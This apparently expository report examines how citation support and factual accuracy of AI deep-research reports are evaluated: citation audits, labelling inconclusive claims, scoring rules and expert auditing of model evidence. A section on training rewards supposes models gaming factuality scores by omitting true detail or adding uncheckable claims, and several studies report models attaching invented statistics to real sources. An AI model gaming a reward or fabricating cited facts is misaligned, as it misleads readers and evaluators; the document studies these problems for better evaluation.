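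Citations to secondary sources are harder still to check. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, Morrone, Hortobágyi and colleagues (2025) had four specialists review an article by Gemini's deep research tool on cross-education, the gain in strength in one limb when a person trains the other. The article credited a finding about inhibition between the brain's hemispheres to a later paper instead of the original experiment, which Hortobágyi had led. A non-specialist who opened the later paper might well find the result there and mark the citation as supported. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) describes the same pattern in tools from Google and OpenAI, which relied mostly on survey papers and summaries, though it covers only a few reports.

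Even a careful reader with the full text may need outside knowledge to see that it supports a claim. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give the example of a news story about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A model's summary stated that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Only a reader who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket would call this supported. In their dataset, which consists of summaries of general texts, about 8% of the sentences depended on outside knowledge in this way. The share is probably higher for scientific papers, where a table might list "tetM" without explaining that it is a tetracycline-resistance gene.

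### How often citations fail

Liu and colleagues ran the first large audit of this kind, testing four search engines that wrote cited answers on 1,450 queries each. Their 34 annotators found that citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and that 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The engines whose answers seemed most helpful tended to have the least accurate citations, perhaps because the more accurate engines copied text from their sources whether or not it answered the question. Four engines are too few to show a general pattern, but annotators shouldn't assume that a helpful answer is well cited.

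SourceCheckup, from Stanford, applied the method to medicine. It put 1,200 medical questions to five models, split the answers into statements and used GPT-4 to compare them with the cited sources, checking more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. According to Stanford HAI, about 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with web search had no support from any source in the same answer, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Only 30% of its answers were fully supported when the questions were based on a Reddit forum where laypeople ask doctors for advice. These figures date from early 2024, and the models are long out of date.

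Physicians reviewed hundreds of the statements, and GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than they agreed with each other. This suggests that GPT-4 was about as good as a physician at this task. It doesn't show that GPT-4 was better, because a consensus removes some individual mistakes. Suppose that each of three doctors is right 90% of the time, independently. Two of them will agree on 82% of statements, but an equally accurate independent checker will agree with their majority on 88%.

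Newer systems are much better at citing real, relevant pages than at representing what those pages contain. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions and used a model to judge each citation. For GPT-5.4, 100.0% of links worked and 94% led to a page on the right topic, but only 48% of citations supported the facts in the text. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 77%. When models could search more, with the limit on tool calls raised from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

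These scores are probably somewhat too low. The judge failed a citation whenever it was uncertain, and it assessed each source separately, so two sources that jointly supported a sentence could both fail. The parser also applied each citation to the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. These problems don't obviously explain why the scores fell with more searching, although longer searches may have produced more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

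A low citation score doesn't necessarily mean the model made things up. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source deep research systems, each with several agents that search, take notes and write. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, only about 31% of the errors in final reports were hallucinations, meaning the agent's own material didn't support the sentence. The rest were citation errors, such as a missing source or reliance on a note that had no source. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and the system often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source.

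The remedy depends on this distinction. On a larger set of questions, telling AI-Q's main agent not to use uncited information raised recall from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%. A single instruction is unlikely to do as much for a system that invents its statistics.

HalluHard separates failures of existence from failures of support most clearly. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and coding, and another model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside coding, the tested model must cite its sources, and an automatic judge looks for the full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the content. For research questions, the failure rates were:

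| Model | Reference wrong | Content unsupported |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed most of the wrong references but left many unsupported claims. With search, 52.6% of GPT-5.2's claims either had a wrong reference or were unsupported, so a checker that only confirmed the references would have missed about 46 of every 53 bad claims. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, which limited how well they could check details. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages and GPT more research papers. Claude's lower failure rate may therefore partly reflect easier sources. The models date from around the start of 2026, and later ones may do better.

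### When a supported claim is still wrong

A report can score perfectly on citation precision and recall and still mislead. Suppose ten trials measured resistance genes in manured fields and only three found an increase. A report that accurately cites those three and omits the other seven scores 100% on both measures. Huang and colleagues warn about such cherry-picking and about outdated or disputed sources.

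Morrone and colleagues report such problems in the cross-education article, which drew on an uncorrected early version of one paper although the final version was free to read. The article also cited mostly open-access journals and left out the most influential experiments, which had appeared in subscription journals. This can happen without any dishonesty, because a system that can't get past a paywall will choose its sources from the papers it can read for free. An annotator who checked only the cited papers would not notice the missing experiments.

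*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Judging adequacy means examining the study's design, date and population, which requires the specialist knowledge that attribution was supposed to make unnecessary.

Some claims can't be checked against a single source. For example, an article about one trial can't establish that most field trials find at least a doubling of resistance genes. An annotator can confirm each trial's result from the citations, but "most" also depends on trials that the report doesn't cite. Claims like this often have no citation, and they seem prone to error. Hirsch and colleagues studied agents in two systems that summarised one document at a time, and found mistakes in 0.9% and 14.9% of their sentences. An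 AI-Q agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of its sentences. The agents ran on different models, so combining documents may not account for the whole difference.

A practical response is to record two verdicts. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its automatic checker to judge whether the original citation supports the claim and, separately, whether all the available evidence does. Extra sources can establish the fact but can't make up for a citation that doesn't support it, and failing to obtain a source doesn't count as contradiction. Several sources may support a claim jointly, as long as the checker doesn't supply a missing premise. For the three-trial report, the checker could mark the citations as supported and the general claim as contradicted.

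### Whether annotators judge support more reliably

Defenders of citation checking can accept all this and still argue that it is better to ask annotators a narrow question they can answer dependably than a broad one they get wrong. In a study by Huang and colleagues, specialists judging whether claims were true labelled only 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly. Agreement on whether a cited work supports a claim looks much better. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports the higher of the two κ values below, from two annotators who checked the claims and search steps in 20 research sessions.

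| Study | Annotators | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Rashkin and colleagues | Nine trained non-specialists | Dialogue, news summaries and tables | 88–92% |
| Fan and colleagues | Two postgraduates | About 120 claims citing research papers | 92.5% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Graduate students, two per sentence | 50 sentences from deep research | κ = 0.71 |
| *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* | Two computer science graduates | About 8,800 claims and actions | κ = 0.83 |

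But these figures measure agreement, while 60.8% measures accuracy, so they can't be compared directly. Most of the known-answer claims also contained errors that Huang and colleagues had planted to be hard to spot. A fairer comparison is with AVeriTeC, where annotators who did fresh searches and judged the same claims reached a κ of 0.62. The two κ values in the table are higher, though the label sets differ. Raw percentages can also make annotators look more reliable than they are. If 80% of claims are unsupported, two people who label at random in that proportion will agree 68% of the time.

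Rashkin and colleagues also compared their annotators with experts. The annotators agreed with each other on 89% of conversational answers and 89% of news summaries, but they agreed with the experts' consensus on only 78% of the answers and 86% of the summaries. The annotators evidently shared some mistakes, which could not be detected by measuring their agreement with each other.

The data therefore support the reply for people who can understand the source. They don't show that outsiders can judge support in specialist papers, which attribution was supposed to make possible. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators were outsiders, but they could skip sources that required expertise. Fan and colleagues' postgraduates read research papers, but they had to study each one first, and about 120 claims took them around ten hours. SourceCheckup used physicians. A direct test would be to give non-specialists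 the full text of cited papers and ask them whether the papers support particular claims, using claims for which the answer is known. Huang and colleagues' collection already contains suitable claims, including some with deliberately misattributed citations.

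## Labelling claims that cannot be settled

Even after searching the web and reading the cited works, annotators will find no decisive evidence for or against some claims, such as the manure sentence's conclusion about wells. Evaluators have to label these claims and decide how to count them, and the counting rule alone can change a score by 40 percentage points.

### How schemes label an unsettled claim

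FEVER uses a single label for all claims that Wikipedia doesn't settle, while AVeriTeC, by Schlichtkrull and colleagues, uses two. About 8% of AVeriTeC's claims are labelled "not enough evidence". Another 6.5% are labelled "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context.

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) includes the form that people used to judge the evidence competing systems found. Evaluators had to copy out the passage that justified a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "conflicting", but they did not need a passage for "not enough evidence". A record of the searches matters most for this label because evaluators cannot quote evidence that is missing.

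VeriScore (Song et al.) labels a claim according to the evidence for and against each of its parts. A claim is supported if every part has evidence for it and none against it. It is contradicted if at least one part has evidence against it and none for it. It is inconclusive if at least one part has neither kind of evidence, or has both. These definitions overlap, because a claim with one refuted part and one unmentioned part is both contradicted and inconclusive.

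Huang and colleagues adapted the definitions to whole sentences for DeepFact-Bench and removed the overlap by applying the rules in order:

1. If a reliable source refutes any part, and no equally strong evidence supports that part, the sentence is contradicted.
2. Otherwise, if any part is unresolved, the sentence is inconclusive.
3. Otherwise, the sentence is supported.

A part is unresolved if it has neither direct support nor a credible refutation, if it depends on a weak inference, or if the evidence conflicts and the conflict can't be clearly resolved. A sentence with no factual claims gets a fourth label, "none". If Lindqvist and Okafor's table gave a ratio of 2.3 instead of 3.2, the manure sentence would be contradicted, regardless of any later findings about the wells.

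Labelling whole sentences also makes "inconclusive" more common, because a single unresolved part is enough.

Some schemes define the label differently. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) checks whether a model's answer follows from a fixed set of documents. It labels a claim "not fully supported" if the documents don't address it, and "inconclusive" only if they are ambiguous or conflict. This makes sense for that task, since a summary shouldn't add facts that its source lacks. It would be a poor rule for judging whether a claim about the world is true, because the web leaves out many true things.

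ExpertQA's scale records how confident the annotator is. Malaviya and colleagues gave their experts five options, from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect", with "unsure" in the middle for those who could not make an informed judgement. The experts could use their own knowledge, the evidence supplied and a little browsing, but the researchers asked them to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. The experts rated just over half of the claims definitely correct. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the time limit may partly explain the experts' caution.

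| Scheme | Nothing found either way | Sources conflict |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking |
| VeriScore | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| DeepFact-Bench | Inconclusive | Inconclusive, unless one side is clearly stronger |
| VeriTrail | Not fully supported | Inconclusive |
| SAFE | Not supported | Supported or not supported |
| ExpertQA | Any of the five levels of confidence | Any of the five levels of confidence |

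The schemes also differ in how much an annotator may infer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example of a claim that half of a population group had been vaccinated by 1 February, when the evidence shows 33% on 31 January. Their annotators could reason that a 17-point rise in a day is unlikely and reject the claim. Under Huang and colleagues' rules, which require a source to refute the claim clearly, a strict annotator might label the claim inconclusive.

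### Why a claim stays unsettled

Unsettled claims can be common. When Song and colleagues' annotators compared 320 claims with search results, they labelled 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42.2% inconclusive. Only 7 of the 135 inconclusive claims had evidence on both sides. The rest had at least one part that no result addressed.

AVeriTeC has far fewer unsettled claims, for at least two reasons. Journalists had already chosen to investigate its claims, and they tend to pick ones they can check. The organisers also discarded any claim on which the verdicts still differed after a second round. Nobody has filtered the claims in a model's report this way, so its share of unsettled claims is probably closer to VeriScore's.

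To see whether more effort would help, Song and colleagues took 15 inconclusive claims, opened the full web pages and searched again. They confirmed one claim about a piece of software from a notice at the bottom of a page, and found weak evidence against another about how batteries discharge. Two were too vague to check, including one about unnamed archaeologists who unearthed Roman weapons near the Colosseum "on a sweltering summer afternoon". The other 11 remained unsettled, so reading full pages instead of search snippets clearly wasn't enough, though the sample is small and a specialist with a library might have settled more.

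In other cases, evidence exists, but the annotator hasn't seen it. Metropolitansky and Larson had annotators check 560 claims from answers about news stories. Each annotator had the nine or ten articles linked to the story. For 13% of the claims, those articles were not enough, and settling the claims required other articles from a collection of 1,479. Without the full collection, annotators could not have distinguished those claims from claims that no article addressed.

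The word "inconclusive" therefore covers several situations, which call for different next steps. The examples below are invented:

| Why the wells claim is unsettled | Example | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence exists | Nobody has compared manure with sewage as a source | New samples from the wells |
| The evidence is inaccessible | A water agency compared them in an unpublished report | A copy from the agency |
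| The search was too short | A published study calls the wells "private groundwater supplies", a phrase the annotator didn't try | Another search, with different terms |
| Experts disagree | Two studies trace the genes by different methods and reach opposite conclusions | A comparison of the methods, or more data |
| The annotator can't follow the material | The study's conclusion depends on an unfamiliar statistical model | A specialist in tracing water pollution |
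| The claim is too vague | The report doesn't say which wells it means | The surrounding text, if it names the region |

Stating a claim more precisely can resolve a disagreement about it. Huang and colleagues discuss a claim in SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, that medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The study behind SciFact's "supported" label found no increase. Later studies with longer follow-up found a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. Both results may be right, because a heart attack during a few years of treatment and high blood pressure after many years are different outcomes. An annotator who writes only "inconclusive" does not record that difference.

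Ding and colleagues use two labels where others might use "unsure". "Out-Dependent" means that the source supports a sentence only with the help of outside knowledge, and the annotator must link to a page containing that knowledge. "Ambiguous" is for sentences with more than one reading, each of which gets its own verdict. In one summary, for example, a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports the sentence if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move.

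Under their scheme, a sentence is "Fabricated" if neither the document nor outside knowledge supports it, even if nothing contradicts it. So if a summary adds a true but obscure fact that the annotators can't verify, they will wrongly label it "Fabricated".

### Recording the cause and the expertise needed

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) show one way to label claims that cannot be settled. They checked the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions from many fields, and could not establish whether 689 of them were valid. They published these questions as a separate set, labelling each with the source of the uncertainty and the expertise needed to resolve it. A question went into this set if resolving it would require unusual assumptions, an authoritative outside reference, knowledge beyond the project's scope, or agreement between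 experts who disagreed.

The tags matter because an uncertain label depends on the checkers as well as the question. Among the questions that did not pass the first check unchanged, more than 92% of problem statements in mathematics and in biology and medicine were valid. In physics, engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a category for other subjects, only 22% to 30% were valid, and most of the rest were uncertain. But Zhai and colleagues limited their repairs to five fields in which they thought experts could reliably agree on an answer, and sent questions with subjective conventions to the uncertain set. Some of the uncertainty in the humanities may therefore reflect these choices more than the quality of the questions.

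Annotators of a model's claims could keep a similar record, but they often can't tell why they couldn't settle a claim. Someone who finds no evidence doesn't know whether none exists or the search was poor, and someone who misunderstands a paper may not realise it. It is safer for the first annotator to record what happened, such as "six queries, no study comparing the routes" or "could not interpret the model in the methods section", so that a specialist can then determine the cause. Only someone who knows the field or has a recent systematic review should conclude that no evidence exists.

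For the wells claim, a useful record would be "inconclusive; no comparison of manure and septic tanks found in 40 minutes; one paper behind a paywall; needs a hydrologist". The organisers could then buy the paper before paying a hydrologist.

### What the counting rule does to a score

Suppose that annotators label 70 of a model's 100 claims supported, 10 contradicted and 20 inconclusive. If inconclusive claims count as wrong, the model scores 70%. If the evaluator drops them, the score is

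$$\frac{70}{70+10}=87.5\%$$

If the other labels are right, the model's true accuracy could be anything from 70%, if all 20 inconclusive claims are false, to 90%, if all are true. In general, if a share $q$ of the inconclusive claims is true, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{S+qI}{S+C+I}$$

where $S$, $C$ and $I$ are the numbers of supported, contradicted and inconclusive claims. Counting inconclusive claims as wrong gives the same result as setting $q$ to 0. Dropping them gives the same result as setting $q$ to 0.875, which assumes that claims nobody could settle are true exactly as often as claims somebody could. Neither assumption has any evidence behind it.

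For Song and colleagues' 320 labelled claims, the first rule gives 55% and the second 95%, and the true figure could be anywhere from 55% to 97%. They chose the first rule and merged contradicted and inconclusive claims into "unsupported", partly because so few claims were contradicted. Since 94% of the claims in the merged category had no clear evidence against them, readers who take "unsupported" to mean "false" would badly misjudge the models.

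The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. Here are two invented models, one that writes about familiar subjects and one that writes about obscure ones:

| Model | Supported | Contradicted | Inconclusive | Score if inconclusive is wrong | Score if inconclusive is dropped | Possible accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar subjects | 85 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 89.5% | 85–90% |
| Obscure subjects | 60 | 2 | 38 | 60% | 96.8% | 60–98% |

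If the second model's 38 inconclusive claims are all true, counting them as wrong penalizes it for choosing subjects on which little has been published. But if it made them all up, dropping them rewards it for inventing claims that nobody can check. When inconclusive claims are dropped, a model could state ten well-known facts, add 90 untraceable details and score 100%.

Counting inconclusive claims as wrong is defensible. A report that states as fact that manure is the main route to the wells has overstated its evidence, even if someone later proves it right. The score then measures whether the model had enough evidence for its claim, and "manure may be a route" would have been acceptable. But the score should be called a support rate, since it doesn't measure accuracy. This scoring also works only if the annotator searched well. If the model relied on a real study that the annotator couldn't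 read because of a paywall, its claim was supported but would be counted as wrong.

Tests of verifiers have the same problem. Huang and colleagues count inconclusive claims as "unsupported" on their own benchmark, so a verifier that wrongly calls all of them false loses no points. For two older benchmarks, they left out claims labelled as lacking information or "not supported". For ExpertQA, they kept only claims that the experts had called definitely correct or definitely incorrect. Leaving out unsettled claims avoids grading a verifier against an unknown answer, but the test then can't show whether the verifier recognises when the evidence is insufficient. This may be hard, since Song and colleagues found that models did worse with three labels than with two.

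Labels can also remain unsettled after specialists review them. When experts reviewed 17 disputed SciFact labels, they sided with the original label in 6 cases and with Huang and colleagues' verifier in 4, and were not confident enough to decide the other 7. Huang and colleagues assumed that the 7 would have split in the same proportion, and estimated the verifier's accuracy at 94.7%. Without that assumption, the accuracy could be anywhere from 93.1% to 96.8%. This range is narrow enough that the assumption hardly matters, but readers need to be given the range to see that.

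### What a model could learn from the label

If developers use the score as a training reward, the counting rule can also discourage a model from including true claims that the verifier can't settle. *Only Say What You Know* uses VeriScore, which gives credit only for supported claims in both precision and recall. Suppose that 20 supported claims make a complete answer. A model that writes exactly those 20 scores 1. If it adds ten true claims that the verifier can't settle, its recall stays at 1, but its precision falls to 0.67 and its score to 0.8.

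Such a reward can even favour the less reliable of two claims. Suppose that an obscure claim is 95% likely to be true, but the verifier would find the evidence only 30% of the time. Its chance of earning credit is

$$0.95\times0.30=0.285$$

A familiar claim that is 80% likely to be true, with evidence that the verifier finds 95% of the time, has a 76% chance of being correctly confirmed. Training would push the model towards the familiar claim. Dropping inconclusive claims from the reward creates the opposite danger, because the model would receive no penalty for a false claim that the verifier couldn't refute.

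Few experiments have tested how strongly real models respond to these incentives. A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same reward, except that only one would lose credit for inconclusive claims. Specialists would then check each copy's obscure claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* provides the closest evidence, reporting that a model can raise a factuality reward by giving less detail. This fits the prediction for the copy that loses credit, but a model could also drop detail because the detail was wrong.

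### No verdict, or a stated probability

Leaving a claim without a verdict keeps guesses out of the gold standard. If an annotator has to choose "supported" or "contradicted", users of the dataset cannot tell that label from one based on a clear passage in a good source. A verifier that correctly reports insufficient evidence would then lose points for disagreeing with a guess. Song and colleagues followed this reasoning and recorded a claim as inconclusive when three annotators chose three different labels.

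However, "inconclusive" treats a claim that is almost certainly true in the same way as one that is almost certainly false. A soil scientist may have good reasons to doubt that manure is the main route to the wells, even though no study has compared the routes. A probability would preserve that judgement. If specialists judged the 20 inconclusive claims in the earlier example to be 60% likely to be true on average, the model's expected accuracy would be

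$$\frac{70+0.6\times20}{100}=82\%$$

ExpertQA's labels "probably correct" and "likely incorrect" are a rough version of this. But when Malaviya and colleagues tested an automatic checker, they counted "definitely correct" and "probably correct" claims as true and all others as false, including those the expert had marked "unsure".

It is hard to know whether the stated probabilities are informative. Huang and colleagues' specialists reported high confidence but got many of the known-answer claims wrong. One way to test an annotator is the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so probabilities that score higher than that are worse than no information.

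This test would work better on a random sample of the inconclusive claims than on known-answer claims, which the organisers chose for having clear answers. Specialists would check the sample with more time and full access to the literature. Suppose an evaluation has 700 supported, 100 contradicted and 200 inconclusive claims. Specialists study 50 of the inconclusive ones and find 30 true and 10 false, with 10 still unsettled, so between 60% and 80% of the sample is true. Ignoring sampling error, this narrows the model's possible accuracy from 70–90% to 82–86%. The organisers can also use the 40 settled claims to check how accurate the annotators' earlier probabilities were.

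A specialist's estimate of how likely a claim is to be true should go in a separate field and should not change the claim's label. A family deciding whether to test its well could use an estimate that manure is 30% likely to be the main source of contamination. Someone checking the report needs to know that it presented an unproven claim as fact, which would still be true if the estimate were 80%.

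## Experts checking alone and experts judging a model's evidence

A specialist who checks a claim from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict. If a model has already searched, the specialist can instead audit its work by comparing its evidence with their own. Huang and colleagues tested both approaches in the study behind DeepFact-Bench. Specialists working alone labelled 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly, and after three rounds of auditing they reached 90.9%. But both percentages depend on an unusual mix of claims, and the study doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from the models.

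### Specialists, reports and planted errors

The specialists were PhD students with first-author publications and reviewing experience in their fields. Huang and colleagues preferred students because professors had often paid less attention to fine detail in earlier trials. Each student wrote six research questions in their own area, and three deep research systems answered two questions each. The student then chose the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 15 reports in five fields, from control theory to public health. The paper doesn't state the number of specialists, but three reports each implies five people, with about 124 claims per person.

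In the pilot, annotators struggled with topics just outside their field, and even those who had once worked on a topic could be unfamiliar with its newest papers. They concentrated well on the first few claims in a long report, but fatigue made their later work worse. When second annotators deferred to the first, agreement could rise without the labels becoming more accurate. These observations shaped the main study, although Huang and colleagues give no measurements for them. Each report had one closely matched specialist, who checked about 40 claims instead of hundreds. The researchers measured the specialist's accuracy using hidden claims with known answers.

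Of the 621 claims in the test set, 143 were known-answer claims. Of these, 23 were sound. They were narrow, cited facts that a model and then a person had compared with the source. The other 120 contained errors that the organisers had planted by altering sentences from the reports. One alteration swapped two citations in a sentence about resistance genes in soil, so that each finding was attributed to the wrong paper. Another changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third changed language learners' persistence from one of several factors behind better listening scores to the primary factor.

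Organisers can make known-answer claims easily, even in fields they don't know well, because they only have to confirm that the alteration introduced an error. These claims can also expose mistakes that all the annotators share. The specialists knew that the work included hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing. About a month after the study, the organisers revealed the known-answer claims, and the specialists confirmed all but one of the labels (99.3%).

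### What 60.8% measures

The specialists labelled 87 of the 143 claims correctly, a score of 60.8%. Someone who labelled every claim "unsupported" without reading it would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims contained planted errors. At most 23 of the specialists' 56 mistakes could have been on sound claims, so they made most of their mistakes by accepting planted errors. They missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors (28%) and at most 56 (47%).

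The same people would probably do better on an ordinary report, where most claims are sound. Suppose that they accepted 90% of sound claims. To get 87 right in the test, they must have caught about 55% of the planted errors. Without the planted errors, 27% of the test claims were unsupported. If natural errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the specialists' accuracy on that mix would be

$$0.73\times0.90+0.27\times0.55\approx0.81$$

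That looks much better than 61%, although about 16% of the claims they accepted would still be wrong. Neither percentage describes the specialists well unless the reader also knows the mix of claims they checked.

A more informative test would report how many planted errors each annotator caught and how many sound claims they wrongly rejected. It would also need more than 23 sound claims, because dividing 23 among five specialists gives fewer than five each, far too few to show whether someone is too suspicious. Some of the sound claims should be broad, because a specialist who accepts a single cited statistic may still reject a correct summary of a whole field.

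Planted errors may also differ from a model's own mistakes. Changing one number in a sentence leaves few other signs of error, while a model that has misunderstood a paper may get several related details wrong. Organisers could include natural errors that specialists had already confirmed in other reports. This would make the test more realistic but take more work to assemble.

### Three rounds of auditing

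Audit-then-Score, a procedure from Huang and colleagues, starts with a specialist's label and the reasons for it. A model then labels the same claim, and if the labels differ, it submits its evidence and reasons as a challenge. An auditor compares the two cases and changes the label only if the model's case is stronger. The organisers score the model after any change, so it doesn't lose points for correcting a human mistake.

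In the study, each specialist audited challenges to their own labels. The organisers told them that people and agents both made mistakes but not how good each agent was. The agents got stronger from round to round:

| Stage | Agent | Accuracy on known-answer claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alone | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| Round 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
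| Round 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85–86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Round 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

Auditing was also quicker than labelling. The last two columns imply that auditing a claim took about 55% as long as the original labelling in the first round, and about 30% as long in later rounds. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the team's own Amazon Science article, attributes the better accuracy to the simpler task, since an auditor compares two concrete cases instead of starting from scratch. The specialists had also become familiar with the reports and the literature by then, which must account for some of the time saved.

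Projects with less money could audit fewer disputes. When Huang and colleagues replayed the study with only half the disputes audited in each round, accuracy reached 72.0% after the first round and 85.3% after the third. With three-quarters audited, it reached 89.5%, almost as high as when all were audited. They also tried changing a label only when a second agent agreed with the specialist. This raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second round but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, so the extra approval blocked some good corrections as well as bad ones.

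Agents could also do the auditing. An agent that compared its own evidence with another agent's did better than the other agent had alone, and it made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker agent was the auditor. The result seemed to depend more on the evidence the two had found than on skill in judging it. Huang and colleagues therefore plan to use mostly agents for future updates, with occasional checks by specialists. Those checks matter because agents with similar training may overlook the same things.

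### What changed in the first round

The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts for the 143 known-answer claims in the first round:

| Before the audit | Claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Specialist and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 |
| Only the agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 143 | 115 |

Alone, the specialists were right on 61% of the claims and the agent on 73%. Together they were right on 80%. The specialists adopted the agent's verdict in 80% of the cases where only the agent was right, and were misled by it in 17% of the cases where only they had been right.

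The specialists therefore settled 51 of the 63 disputes correctly, while always trusting the agent would have settled only 40. This suggests that they were judging the evidence, but always siding with whoever had found fault would have settled about 53 correctly if the disputes contained the same share of planted errors as the whole set. So their success isn't strong evidence that they could tell a good criticism from a bad one.

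Somewhat reassuringly, the specialists hadn't started to accept every criticism. After three rounds of challenges, they still labeled 73% of the test claims without a planted error "supported".

The specialist and the agent agreed on 80 known-answer claims, and 16 of those, or 20%, had the wrong label. Nobody corrected any of the 16 in the first round, but this is little evidence of how good the specialists' judgement is, because the procedure sends claims to the auditor only when the labels differ. The rate would be lower in a report with fewer errors, but agreement clearly doesn't prove that a label is right. At least three of the 16 had the right label by the end, presumably because a later agent disagreed.

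The agent was useful partly because it made different mistakes from the specialists. The specialists had been wrong on 56 claims and the agent on 39. If those mistakes had been independent, they would have overlapped on about

$$143\times\frac{56}{143}\times\frac{39}{143}\approx15$$

claims, almost exactly the 16 observed. A more accurate agent might add less if it relied on the same familiar papers as the specialist and misread them in the same way.

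### Whether the agents caused the improvement

Huang and colleagues had no comparison group that rechecked the claims without an agent. By the third round, the specialists had spent more time on the reports and returned to many of the claims several times, so they might have found some of their mistakes anyway.

A larger study of crowdworkers shows that practice alone can improve accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had them judge 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their average accuracy without assistance rose from 75.1% in the first wave of the study to 82.7% in the third, after the same pool of people had practised. DeepFact's experts, by comparison, gained 20 points in the first audit round and 30 over all three. The tasks and people were too different to subtract one increase from the other, but practice could plausibly account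 for a noticeable part of DeepFact's gain.

A challenge also tells specialists where to look, so they may find the mistake without reading the model's evidence. To separate these effects, the organisers could randomly assign specialists to three groups and give each group the same amount of time to recheck the claims. The first group would check again without further information, the second would learn which labels a model disputed, and the third would also see the model's evidence. Only the difference between the second and third groups would measure the value of the evidence.

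Whatever the cause, the specialists did get better at catching errors. They finished with 130 of the 143 claims labeled correctly, so they caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors, or 89%, compared with at most 73% when working alone. Their accuracy on the 23 sound claims is less clear. The 13 remaining mistakes could all be planted errors they missed, or they could all be sound claims they wrongly rejected, which would be more than half of the sound claims.

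The results are also uncertain because the study had only five specialists, all PhD students. Huang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 15 reports and estimated that the third round improved accuracy by 4.9 points over the second, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 7.9. But each specialist checked three of those reports, so the reports aren't independent. The study shows that auditing sometimes works very well, but not how much it would help specialists in general.

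### Missed errors in medical answers

Human annotators missed even more errors in a study of chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) split 541 answers into short sections. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers checked the sections for errors, as did GPT-5. General practitioners and a separate group of fact-checkers then reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of which were ones where the annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

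An individual annotator found only about 20% of the errors, according to the reviewers. GPT-5 found 71% of them according to the general practitioners and 80% according to the fact-checkers, and 90% of the sections it flagged contained an error. This comparison favours GPT-5 because the reviewers had looked at the sections it flagged. But it still found 67% to 74% of the errors in new runs whose additional flags nobody reviewed.

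Without the review, most of GPT-5's flags would have looked like false alarms. The annotators all agreed on an error in only six sections. If the organisers had used only the sections with unanimous labels as their gold standard, GPT-5 would have found five of the six errors, but only 2% of its flags would have counted as correct. In nearly all of the apparent false alarms, the annotators had probably missed something.

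The reviewers weren't a reliable gold standard either. When two general practitioners reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67%. Since the reviewers found errors in most sections, they could agree fairly often by chance.

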